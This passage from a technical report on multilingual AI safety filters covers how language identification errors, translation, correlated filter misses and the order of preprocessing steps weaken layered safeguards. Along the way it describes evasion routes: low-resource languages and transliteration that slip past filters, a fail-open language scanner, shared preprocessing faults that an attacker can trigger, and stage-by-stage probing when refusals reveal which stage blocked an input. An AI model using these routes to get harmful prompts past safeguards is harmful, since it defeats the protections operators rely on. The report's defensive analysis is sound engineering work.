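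The shares add up to 1 even if the true language is missing from the list, so a high share means only that the text fits one language better than the others listed. Fedorova and colleagues describe the consequences for OpenLID, an identifier based on fastText. Its second version covered about 200 languages and assigned everything, including program code and garbled characters, to one of them. The builders of a large web collection discarded labels with shares below 0.5, but some languages still accumulated large amounts of material that didn't belong to them. The researchers call this the "trash bin" phenomenon, and it affected Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. The same version recognized Serbian only in Cyrillic script. When people checked the collection by hand, they found that half of the text labeled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin script.

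Version 3 has a separate class for text that is not language, and it covers Serbian in both scripts. But with a threshold of 0.5, it recognized only 54% of Latin-script Serbian sentences from parliamentary debates and 31% of Serbian Twitter users. Fedorova and colleagues also tested accepting a label only when a second identifier, GlotLID, gave the same one. This method produced the fewest false labels on general benchmarks, but on the Twitter data the two identifiers' labels never matched, so no text received a label.

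### UniLID, an identifier based on a tokenizer

*What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called UniLID, which turns the Unigram tokenizer into a language identifier. All languages share one vocabulary, but each has its own token probabilities. For each language, the program finds the most probable split of the text into tokens, as an ordinary Unigram tokenizer would. It then picks the language whose best split has the highest probability. The token "die", for example, is more probable in German, where it is an article, than in English.

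UniLID's main advantage is that it needs little training data. In a test with 235 languages, it reached 69% accuracy from five examples per language, while fastText reached 10.5%. With 50 examples, UniLID reached 93%. A developer can also add a language without retraining the others, which would help an operator who finds that the identifier works poorly for a particular group of users.

The gap narrows when data is plentiful. On held-out text in 1,940 languages, a version of UniLID with corrections for poorly documented languages had an F1 score of 0.949, compared with 0.933 for fastText. The two performed about equally well when spelling noise corrupted up to 10% of the text, and fastText did better at higher noise levels. UniLID also chooses from a fixed list of languages, so it has the same difficulty with languages not on the list.

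### Error rates on real text

Developers have usually tested language identifiers on clean, professionally translated text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked speakers of 109 languages to label text from the web, collected 373,230 lines, and compared eight identifiers. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of them, averaged over languages.

| Identifier | Clean text, supported languages | Web text, supported languages | Web text, all 109 languages |
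|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 34.3 |

In the last column, an identifier scores zero for every language it does not support. The clean and web texts cover different sets of languages, so the drop between them is not due to noise alone. Ambiguous text explains little of the drop. People who labelled the same line genuinely disagreed in only 2.3% of cases, mostly about varieties of Arabic. The true error rates may be higher, because the researchers used existing identifiers to find text for people to label, which underrepresents languages those tools miss.

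These averages give a language with few users the same weight as English. A service with mostly English and Spanish traffic would therefore mislabel a much smaller share of its messages than the table suggests, but an attacker can choose to write in a language that is often mislabeled.

Using a large language model to identify the language does not solve the problem. In a smaller test by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GPT-5 scored nearly as well as GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5) but much worse on African languages (66.6 against 90.6). OpenAI has since released stronger models, but a large model still needs far more computation than a small identifier.

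*DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) measured how the type of text affects language identification. GlotLID scored 93.3 on professional translations, 71.8 on tweets and 64.6 on a collection of less common languages. The score on that collection rises to 87.1 when only the languages GlotLID supports are counted, so missing languages explain most of the drop. The score on tweets stays at 71.8 when counted the same way, so the loss there probably comes from informal writing. The amount of training data also matters. On children's stories, GlotLID scored 97.2 in the best-documented languages and 62.5 in the least-documented ones, while CLD3 scored 97.7 and zero.

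An average can also hide a near-total failure in one language. In *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) tested three identifiers on 200 texts, 40 each in Somali, English, Arabic, French and Swahili. A common fastText model, lid.176, recognized 3 of the 40 Somali texts, a recall of 0.075. GlotLID missed 11, mostly by assigning them to other African languages such as Oromo and Kinyarwanda. The oldest tool, langdetect, had the highest Somali F1 score, 0.884 compared with GlotLID's 0.829, but the sample is too small to show which of the two is better. It is large enough to show that lid.176 is unsuitable for identifying Somali, since a result of 3 in 40 would be unlikely if the model's true recall were above about 20%. Dahir was the only annotator, so it would still be useful for a second person to check the labels.

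The attraction of lid.176 is its speed of about 179,000 texts per second on a laptop, compared with 417 for langdetect. That difference matters when sorting billions of web pages, but a chat service gains little from it because even langdetect takes only about 2.4 milliseconds per text, much less than the 19 milliseconds the smaller Prompt Guard 2 takes to scan one segment.

### Messages in two languages

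Many people switch languages within a sentence. Ojo and colleagues collected such sentences in ten language pairs, took the two highest-ranked languages from each identifier and checked whether both were correct. The best result was 16%, by OpenLID on Basque and Spanish. No identifier reached 0.5% on English and Hindi.

This is largely because each training text has one correct label, so the identifier learns to assign nearly all the probability to a single language, and the ranking of the rest means little. The identifiers often found only one of the two languages in a mixed text, with a bias towards dominant ones such as English. A pipeline that relies on the top label would therefore tend to send a mixed English and Hindi message to its English filter, which may interpret only part of it correctly.

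### Deliberately altered text

These results all concern ordinary errors, and there appears to be no published attack on the language identifier of a deployed AI service. The closest evidence comes from *CHALIS* (2026), a benchmark of difficult cases that includes deliberate changes to spelling and script. The identifiers tested scored almost perfectly before the changes.

Changing the script did the most consistent damage. When Slavic text normally written in Cyrillic appeared in Latin letters, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID scored zero in every test. CLD3 kept an F1 score of 0.76 for Russian and 0.68 for Bulgarian in one style of transliteration, but failed on Macedonian and Serbian. Missing accents did less harm, and most systems stayed above 0.80. One spacing change reduced every system to zero except fastText, which scored 0.12. Cleaning up the characters before identification might reverse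 a spacing change like this, but it would not restore the original script.

*CHALIS* did not test whether a safety filter would then miss harmful text, or whether a target model would still understand it. But people without a Cyrillic keyboard often type Russian in Latin letters, so the weakness affects a pipeline even when nobody is attacking it.

### Four pipeline designs

The damage from a wrong label depends on how the pipeline uses the label. The table compares how exposed four common designs are to each of the three failures.

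| Design | Wrong label | Poor translation | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block unsupported languages | Blocks permitted text or admits text the filter cannot read | No effect | Matters in every permitted language |
| Translate into English first | Foreign text may skip the translator | Filter judges the wrong meaning | Matters only in English |
| Use one filter per language | Text reaches the wrong filter | No effect | Varies by filter |
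| Use one multilingual filter | No effect | No effect | Matters in every language |

### Blocking unsupported languages

Vendors' own documentation gives a good reason to block some languages. In *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS describes the filters in its service for hosted AI models as "ineffective" in unsupported languages and urges customers to test the languages they plan to use.

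Support also differs between filters within the same product. In the Standard tier, the content filters cover more than 80 languages and script variants, but AWS has tuned them for 17 of these and only tested them on the rest. In the Classic tier, they cover English, French and Spanish, and the word filters are also limited to those three. The Standard tier supports Somali, Hausa, Amharic and Zulu for denied topics (subjects the customer has banned), but doesn't list them for content filters. A correctly labelled Somali message could therefore be checked effectively for banned topics but not for harmful content. An operator needs either a separate list of permitted languages for each filter or a single list of the languages that all the filters support.

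The language check can also let unsupported text through. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from the security company Protect AI, compares the language of a prompt with a list of permitted languages. According to Protect AI's *Language Scanner*, the check fails open, returning "valid" and a risk score of zero if no language exceeds the threshold.

Suppose an operator permits only English and a message arrives in Somali, which is not among the 20 languages that the documentation names for the underlying classifier. The message passes if the classifier confidently mistakes it for English. It may also pass if the classifier spreads its shares over several languages, because none may exceed the threshold. The check stops the message only if the classifier confidently mistakes it for another language on its list. The check is therefore unreliable for languages the classifier does not know, and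 safety filters are often weak in those languages too.

Leniency has a practical reason, since a service that blocked every message whose language it could not identify would reject "OK" and telephone numbers. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues removed lines of fewer than ten characters from their benchmark because many had no identifiable language. But the documented rule applies to messages of any length, so a long message in an unknown language gets the same treatment as a two-letter reply.

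The toolkit's maintainers are unlikely to correct it. They have archived the project, and its last release was in May 2025, according to Cankurt's product review *LLM Guard*, updated in October 2026. Anyone still using the toolkit should test how their installed version handles text with no clear language.

Blocking can also prevent a filter from judging text it supports. Amazon's content filters support Russian written in Latin letters, but three identifiers in *CHALIS* scored zero on this kind of text. If one of those identifiers ran before the filter, the pipeline might reject or misroute a message that the filter could have judged.

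### Translating first

A translator lets an operator use one good English filter for every language. For their X-Guard system, Upadhayay and Behzadan started with a translation model for 50 languages and extended it to 132. They included harmful text in the training data because they suspected that existing translators had seen little of it and might translate it badly.

To test the system, Upadhayay and Behzadan translated 500 AI responses into each language. The filter judged 97.2% of the English texts correctly, but its accuracy across all 132 languages was 70.4%. Since the content was the same, the drop must come from how the system handles other languages. They traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. The translator averaged 39.7 for its original languages and 19.1 for the added ones on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference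 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The next table compares the system's accuracy with that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which reads each language directly.

| Language | X-Guard, with translation | Llama Guard 3, without translation |
|---|---|---|
| English (no translation needed) | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
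| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

Translation helped most in Hindi and did the most harm in French, even though French is one of the best-documented languages. Operators therefore cannot assume that translation is risky only for small languages. The results may be too favourable, because Google's translation service produced the translator's training data and the test texts were also translations. Native slang could cause more errors.

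If the translator turns a threat into an innocent sentence, the filter classifies it as harmless (*h(t(x))* = 0), but the target model still receives the original threat. If the language identifier mislabels a message as English, the message skips the translator, and the English filter has to classify it in its original language.

The design has an advantage with mixed-language prompts if the system recognizes them. X-Guard checks for a known style of prompt that combines several languages, and translates the parts one at a time. It judged 83 of 100 such prompts correctly, compared with 62 for Llama Guard 3. Half of the prompts were harmless, so flagging everything would have scored only 50.

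### Choosing a filter by language

A filter for a single language can learn that language's slang and spelling habits, as Baszta does for Polish. But each added language needs its own filter, training data and threshold, and the language identifier determines which filter checks each message.

Misidentifying a message's language matters much more for some pairs of languages than for others. Speakers of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian mostly understand one another, so a Croatian filter would probably work on a Serbian message, but a Kinyarwanda filter would probably not work on a Somali one. An identifier's F1 score counts both errors equally. A more useful measure for routing is how often a message goes to a filter that does not work on its language.

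A natural safeguard is to run the filters for the two or three highest-ranked languages and block the message if any filter flags it. This multiplies the computation and raises the chance of a false alarm, and the extra rankings contain little information. Fedorova and colleagues found that only the top language usually receives a substantial share, followed by "a long tail of small numbers". The results on mixed sentences support this, since the correct second language rarely ranked second.

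### One multilingual filter

A multilingual filter reads the message in its original language, so it needs neither a language label nor a translation. However, safety examples are hard to obtain in enough languages. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) addresses this by training on 13 languages and relying on similarities between languages to cover 100. Bansal and Mishra started from XLM-R, a model already trained on ordinary text in all 100, and grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similarly the model represents them. They then translated safety examples into one or two well-documented languages from each cluster.

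The larger version of CREST, with about 500 million parameters, had an average F1 score of 86.3 in English. In 11 languages with no safety examples in its training data, it scored between 82.6 and 86.3. In a separate experiment, a filter trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. On prompts that mix languages, CREST scored 92.5, Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9, and DuoGuard, another small multilingual filter, scored 53.1. These scores do not show how many harmless mixed-language messages CREST would block.

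The safety examples and most of the non-English tests were machine translations, which tend to be more uniform than text people write themselves. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this limits the results. On a collection of naturally written, culturally specific examples, the larger version scored 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4, while a version of PolyGuard, a filter for 17 languages, scored 75.7. Covering 100 languages in translation is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear.

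Multilingual training can also harm ordinary users. If most non-English training examples are attacks, the filter may learn to treat a foreign language as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a filter trained on harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages. On seven benchmarks, its smaller version wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. These averages do not show whether the false positive rate is similar across languages, as it should be if the balanced data works as intended.

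### Weak filters in known languages

Identifying a language perfectly would not help a filter that performs poorly in that language. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach raised the bypass rate of a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79% by translating harmful prompts into languages with little training data (cited in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*).

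Language coverage has since grown. Of two filters from 2025, PolyGuard officially covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119. Sabadin and colleagues tested whether such coverage means a filter can tell harmful text from similar harmless text. They used hate speech without slurs or open insults, and harmless messages that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Native-speaking experts had written or checked the examples in 11 languages.

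The table gives the AUC for three filters, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful examples and their accuracy on harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues use this as the human standard.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
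|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The two larger filters were much better than the small one in nine of the languages, but barely better in Arabic and no better in Latin-script Hindi. PolyGuard's training included both languages. The filters received the text directly, so a language identifier or translator can't have caused the errors.

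At its normal setting, the larger Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the hateful examples in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Latin-script Hindi. PolyGuard missed fewer (16% in Arabic and 40% in Latin-script Hindi), but it flagged 69% and 57% of the harmless look-alikes in those languages. Changing the threshold would therefore not solve the problem.

These examples were deliberately difficult, and developers had built the filters to judge requests to an AI model, not hate speech, so the miss rates do not predict how often the filters would fail in an ordinary chat service. The differences between languages are more informative because every language had the same kinds of examples.

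The Hindi result also shows that a language name can be too coarse a label. Amazon has tuned its content filters for Hindi, but it lists Hindi written in Latin letters only under denied topics. A pipeline that labels both kinds of text "Hindi" would treat them as equally well protected. OpenLID-v3's labels specify both language and script, so an operator could set separate rules for each combination, but only for combinations on the identifier's list.

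## How errors combine when stages are chained

An operator whose safety filter performs poorly in Arabic may add a second filter, hoping it will catch what the first misses. How much this helps depends on how often the two filters miss the same messages. If both receive text from the same preprocessing step, a fault in that step can cause both to fail on the same message, however different they are.

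### Three filters behind one shared step

Suppose three filters each miss 10% of harmful inputs, and any one of them can block an input. A harmful input passes only if all three miss it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one filter does not change the chance that the others miss, this happens for 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of harmful inputs.

Now suppose that the three filters share a preprocessing step that hides the harmful content in 5% of cases. All three pass those inputs. They also pass 0.1% of the remaining 95%, so the pipeline misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, of harmful inputs, which is about fifty times as many as before.

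For *n* filters with miss rates *m*₁ to *mₙ* and a shared step that hides the content in a share *s* of cases, the pipeline's miss rate is

*M* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *mₙ*.

False positives combine differently, because a harmless input gets through only if every filter passes it. Filters with independent errors and false positive rates *f*₁ to *fₙ* together flag a share

*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *fₙ*)

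of harmless inputs. For three filters at 1% each, *F* is 2.97%, or about 3%. The table assumes that every filter misses 10% of harmful inputs and flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Filters | Missed, no shared fault | Missed, shared fault in 1% of cases | Missed, shared fault in 5% of cases | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
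| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% |

When a shared preprocessing step fails in 5% of cases, adding a fourth and fifth filter does little except increase false alarms. Halving the miss rate of each of the first three filters lowers the overall miss rate only from 5.1% to 5.0%, while halving the shared step's fault rate lowers it to 2.6%.

The formula for *M* holds only if the step hides the content completely from the filters but not from the target model. If each filter still caught half of the affected inputs, independently of the others, the total would be 0.7%. The 10% must also come from tests on inputs that the step leaves intact. If the operator measured it with the step in place, the 10% already includes the 5%, and the total is slightly lower, at 5.0%.

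The most doubtful assumption is that the filters err independently on everything else. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that if five safety techniques each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is one in ten billion.

Adding a filter that only blocks text cannot increase the number of misses, even if the filters' errors are not independent. A component that also rewrites the text can increase misses, because it changes what later filters read.

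The 10% and 1% are only round numbers. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, found that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. If their errors were independent, a filter that blocked anything either model flagged would miss 4.3% of harmful content and block 86.5% of harmless content. Adding OLMo would nearly halve Llama's misses, but the pair would still block too much harmless content to be usable for most services.

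### Common-cause failure

Engineers know this problem from machinery. A second cooling pump does not protect a power plant from an electrical failure if both pumps draw on the same supply. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, Rausand and Lundteigen define a common-cause failure as the failure of several components from a shared cause. They credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the subject and date its first guideline to 1975.

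The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests a simple way to include such failures in a calculation, called the beta-factor model. In this model, β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. In the example with the 5% fault, each filter misses 14.5% of harmful inputs, and the shared step accounts for 5 of those 14.5 percentage points, so β is about 34%.

When the components are good, shared-cause misses can still account for most joint failures even if β is much smaller. Suppose three filters each miss only 1%, and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause. The shared cause then defeats all three in 0.1% of cases, more than a thousand times as often as three independent misses coincide.

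Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from long operating records, but no comparable data appear to exist for the preprocessing steps of AI services. Worn pumps also fail at unpredictable times, whereas a fault in a resizing rule or tokenizer usually recurs whenever the same input arrives.

Components can fail together even when they share no parts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson on programs that different people had written independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and again found many joint failures. In a study of twelve models by Nogueira and colleagues,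 a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

### Are the errors of different filters correlated?

For two filters that read the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate:

*P* = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)),

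where ρ is the correlation between the filters' misses. If each filter misses 10%, *P* is 1% when ρ is 0 and rises by 0.9 percentage points for every 0.1 of correlation, up to 10%. At that point the second filter is worthless.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, miss the same harmful action. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%, a correlation (ρ) of 0.43. A layer of 174 text-pattern rules missed 13.4% of the actions. This layer and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

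Yang also expresses each result as the number of independent layers that would perform equally well:

*N* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two judges are worth 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge are worth 2.1. By the same measure, the three filters behind the faulty step, which miss 14.5% each and 5.1% together, are worth about 1.5.

Using judges from different vendors did not make their errors independent. Improving one layer also did not always improve the whole system. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but every set of three judges already caught the additional cases these rules caught.

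These results support combining different kinds of filter, with some reservations. The rule layer missed 53% of the actions in an area its rules did not target, so its errors can be independent and still far too frequent. On another team's collection, where every layer missed most cases, the errors of rule and judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang found no correlation between the errors of the rules and the judges, but had too little data to establish that they were independent.

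The figures also depend on how uncertain cases are counted. One judge missed 1.4% of actions if a request for human review counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it did not. The lower figure is valid only for a service where someone reviews those requests.

### Why filters miss the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee, whose work Yang cites, showed that independently built components can have correlated errors just because some inputs are harder than others for all of them. Suppose that one input in ten is hard, and that three filters each miss 1% of easy inputs and 91% of hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Each filter misses 10% of inputs overall, but all three miss about 7.5%, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent across all inputs.

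Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate request difficulty from other causes of overlap in which attacks succeed. They attacked a model protected by each of seven safeguards in turn, using the same 100 harmful requests, and compared which requests succeeded. For no pair of safeguards did the successful requests overlap detectably more than they did between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Among the pairs without the strongest safeguard, request difficulty explained 71% of the overlap on one target model and 34% on another. Separate tests of the safeguards still predicted their combined performance poorly. On the first model, six layers together let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% predicted from the separate tests.

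An operator therefore cannot conclude from a correlation that preprocessing is at fault. The 5% fault in the worked example would produce a ρ of 0.31 between any two of the filters, well within the range that Yang found among judges. To identify the cause, the operator has to repeat the test on inputs that bypass the suspect step.

Agreement between filters is just as ambiguous, because two filters can disagree when they define harm differently as well as when they make different errors. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Llama Guard scored only 0.34 and 0.30 with them. Llama Guard could therefore be a useful partner for either, but its categories come from a different policy, and some of the disagreement may reflect that difference.

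*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that when two models agree, their agreement alone does not show whether both are correct or both have made the same error. An alarm that goes off when filters disagree will therefore fail to go off when one faulty step causes them all to make the same error. Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated.

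One benefit of overlap is fewer false positives. If three filters each flagged the same 1% of harmless inputs, they would flag 1% in total, instead of the 3% they would flag with no overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed found overlap when they tested seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts. At least one safeguard led to a refusal for 60 of the prompts, compared with 81 expected if the refusals had been independent. But the combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had caused the model to refuse on its own. Two of the safeguards altered the input or the instructions before the model answered, so combining the safeguards created new errors.

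### The order of the steps

Faults accumulate across consecutive preprocessing steps, whereas the miss rates of redundant filters multiply. If each of four steps independently hides the harmful content in 1.3% of cases, the content survives all four in 0.987⁴ = 94.9% of cases. This produces the 5% fault in the example, even though each step seems reliable.

In practice, each step works on the output of the one before, so the steps are not independent. Ali and Smith describe "higher-order" parser differentials, in which converting data from one format affects how software reads another. They note that the components may each appear free of bugs. Changing the order of the steps can therefore change the result even if every step works as designed.

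Unicode has a code point for the angstrom, a unit of length, that looks exactly like the Scandinavian letter Å. One set of rules for user names disallows the unit sign but permits the letter. In Schudt (2017), *RFC 8264 / 8265 Order of rules*, a developer asks whether software should apply this check before or after converting the sign to the letter. Software that checks first rejects a name containing the sign, while software that converts first accepts it.

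Running stages in the wrong order can let bad input through. *Incorrect Behavior Order*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that validate input before converting it to canonical form and so miss data that becomes invalid during the conversion. A safety filter placed before the last clean-up step has this weakness.

*PRECIS Framework* (Saint-Andre and Blanchet, 2017), an internet standard for text such as user names, puts the validity check last. It converts letter case before normalization, so one pass may not be enough. Lower-casing "Acme™" gives "acme™", and NFKC normalization then turns the trademark sign into two capitals, giving "acmeTM". A second pass produces "acmetm", which no longer changes. The standard recommends repeating the rules until the text is stable and rejecting it if it still changes after three extra passes, so the procedure fails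 closed.

Lower-casing can also depend on the language, as the IETF, an internet standards body, recognizes in its guidance. The Turkish word for heat, written "ISI" in capitals, becomes "ısı" under Turkish rules but "isi", a form of the word for soot, under English rules. A pipeline should therefore identify the language before lower-casing, at least if it handles Turkish.

Sometimes the language identifier needs clean text first. *Script Normalization for Unconventional Writing of Under-Resourced Languages in Bilingual Communities* (Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos, 2023) studies minority languages that people often write with the letters of a dominant neighbouring language. The F1 score of a standard fastText identifier fell from 0.69 on conventional spelling to 0.37 when the researchers replaced as many letters as possible with those of the dominant language.

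Models trained to restore the usual spelling improved some translations and worsened others. For Sorani Kurdish written in Arabic letters, restoring the spelling raised the quality of an English translation from 4.7 to 24.5 BLEU, compared with 30.8 for the original text. For Kashmiri written in Urdu letters, the translator had translated the altered text well, and restoring the spelling lowered a score based on matching short character sequences from 55.1 to 36.0. These tests used artificially altered text, so the size of the effects on real messages is less certain.

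Each clean-up model handled one combination of language and borrowed script, so a pipeline has to identify the language before it can choose a model. But it may not be able to identify the language until the text has been cleaned up. One way to avoid this problem is to train the language identifier on altered spelling. The researchers' own identifiers scored 0.89 on the most heavily altered text but only 0.51 on conventional spelling, which the researchers link to having far less training data than fastText. Training on both kinds of spelling gave a score of 0.72 on a mixture, slightly better than fastText's 0.69. Adding altered examples to the training data also helped the AI-text detectors.

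Tokenization can magnify errors left by earlier steps. In the same study, the translator often tolerated a wrong letter inside a word but mistranslated sentences when wrong characters could affect how the text split into tokens.

Splitting a long text before translating it can also change its meaning. The German sentence "Ich höre morgen mit dem Training auf" means "I'm stopping training tomorrow", but if a segment ends before "auf", the translator receives a verb that normally means "hear". Translating first keeps the sentence whole. Translation also changes the text's length, so whether the translated text fits the filter's limit depends on its token count, not the original's.

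For most text pipelines, these examples support starting with light normalization, then language identification, language-specific clean-up, translation, and finally tokenization and splitting. The Kashmiri result shows that no order suits every language, and a mistake in an early step still passes to all the later ones.

### Why averages do not describe an attacker

All the miss rates above are averages over test inputs, so they describe what happens when harmful inputs arrive in roughly the same proportions as in the test. But an adaptive attacker looks for the inputs on which the pipeline fails.

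In the worked example, the shared fault affects 5% of harmful inputs. An attacker who can trigger it at will uses only inputs from that 5%, so *s* and *M* both become 1 in the formula, regardless of how many filters follow or how good they are. The input filters then stop none of the attacker's inputs, and the only remaining defenses are the target model and any response filter.

Even an attacker who knows nothing about the fault benefits from repeated attempts. With 50 inputs drawn at random, the chance that at least one passes is about 5% if the pipeline misses 0.1% of such inputs, and 93% if it misses 5.1%. A fixed preprocessing rule usually fails the same way each time, so an attacker who finds the fault once can usually reuse it.

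Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements show that a safeguard's performance depends heavily on the attack. One filter, which looks for improbable text, blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. Their strongest safeguard, an 8-billion-parameter filter, let 3% of attempts succeed under one automated attack and 19% under another that made far fewer attempts. They point out that engineering models of joint failure assume a fixed distribution of demands on the system, but here an attacker chooses the demands and can look for what the safeguards have in common.

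Average error rates are still useful for estimating false positives and harm from people who don't adapt to the filters, because ordinary users aren't trying to trigger false alarms. For attackers, a better measure is the effort needed to find a weakness, such as Anthropic's count of serious weaknesses found per query.

### What a refusal reveals

A pipeline that reveals which stage blocked an input can make it much easier for an attacker to find one that passes every stage. A padlock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations. If each dial clicked at the right digit, anyone could open it in at most 30 tries by setting one dial at a time.

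If three independent filters each miss 10% of harmful inputs, an attacker who learns only that an input failed needs 1,000 random attempts on average to pass all three. If each filter's result is visible separately, the attacker can work on one filter at a time and may need only about 30 attempts. This comparison is simplified, because a change that gets an input past one filter may cause another to block it. But *STACK*, a study published by FAR.AI, confirms that attackers can defeat a safeguard pipeline stage by stage, and it recommends countermeasures.

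Error messages from preprocessing steps, such as one saying that a language is unsupported or an image is too large, can also reveal which stage refused an input. Response times may reveal this too, since a simple early check can refuse an input sooner than a large filter later in the chain. Using the same refusal message for every stage removes the most obvious clue, but then honest users can't tell whether to shorten a message, switch languages or send a smaller image. A service can reasonably explain limits it already publishes, such as a maximum file size, while keeping individual filters' verdicts in its internal logs.

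## Which stage fails first in tests of whole pipelines

The best way to find which stage of a pipeline lets harmful inputs through is to change only one stage and measure the whole pipeline again. Testing stages separately is not enough, because a later stage may offset or worsen the effects of an earlier fault. Few published studies change a single stage of an AI pipeline and measure the whole, and fewer still change a preprocessing stage. Most of those that do are about object or face recognition, so their results apply to safety filters only by analogy.

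### What counts as evidence

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reviews the evaluations of 19 layered defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of the user or developer. Sixteen evaluations measured a stage's contribution by removing it or running it alone. Five tried a different model in a stage. None left the stage in place and fixed its verdict at "malicious" or "harmless", a test that would show how much the verdicts themselves matter.

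The result can depend heavily on the choice of test. The researchers' own gateway, BARBICAN, screens the calls that an AI agent makes to outside tools, and one of its classifiers judges only borderline inputs. Switching that classifier off changed 12, 135 or 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on whether the software treated the unjudged inputs as malicious, left them unresolved or let them continue. Holding the classifier's verdict fixed showed that it could affect at most 152 decisions. Most of the 674 changes therefore came from the rules around the classifier, though a standard report would have attributed them all to the classifier itself.

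A preprocessing step gives no verdict to fix, so the equivalent test is to repair the step or swap it for another version. Mady and colleagues did this for text normalization when they compared eight configurations of AI-text detectors. Normalization made a large difference in detecting text with altered characters, but some weaknesses appeared in all eight. Detection of paraphrased text, for example, ranged from 75.9% to 90.4%.

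### One step in front of an image classifier

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) is the best-known test of this kind. It put a preprocessing step in front of an image classifier and measured how much standard attacks had to alter a photograph to change its label. The attacks could submit images and see only the resulting labels. A single preprocessing step made them up to seven times less effective, with the average distortion rising from 3.7 to 28.5. Running the attacks longer and tuning them carefully did not eliminate the difference.

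Attackers who knew the step did much better. The table gives the average distortion for the strongest attack for which any wrong label counted as success. Lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Preprocessing step | Attacker unaware of the step | Attacker who knows the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Cropping | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resizing | 20.6 | 4.5 |
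| Bilinear resizing | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

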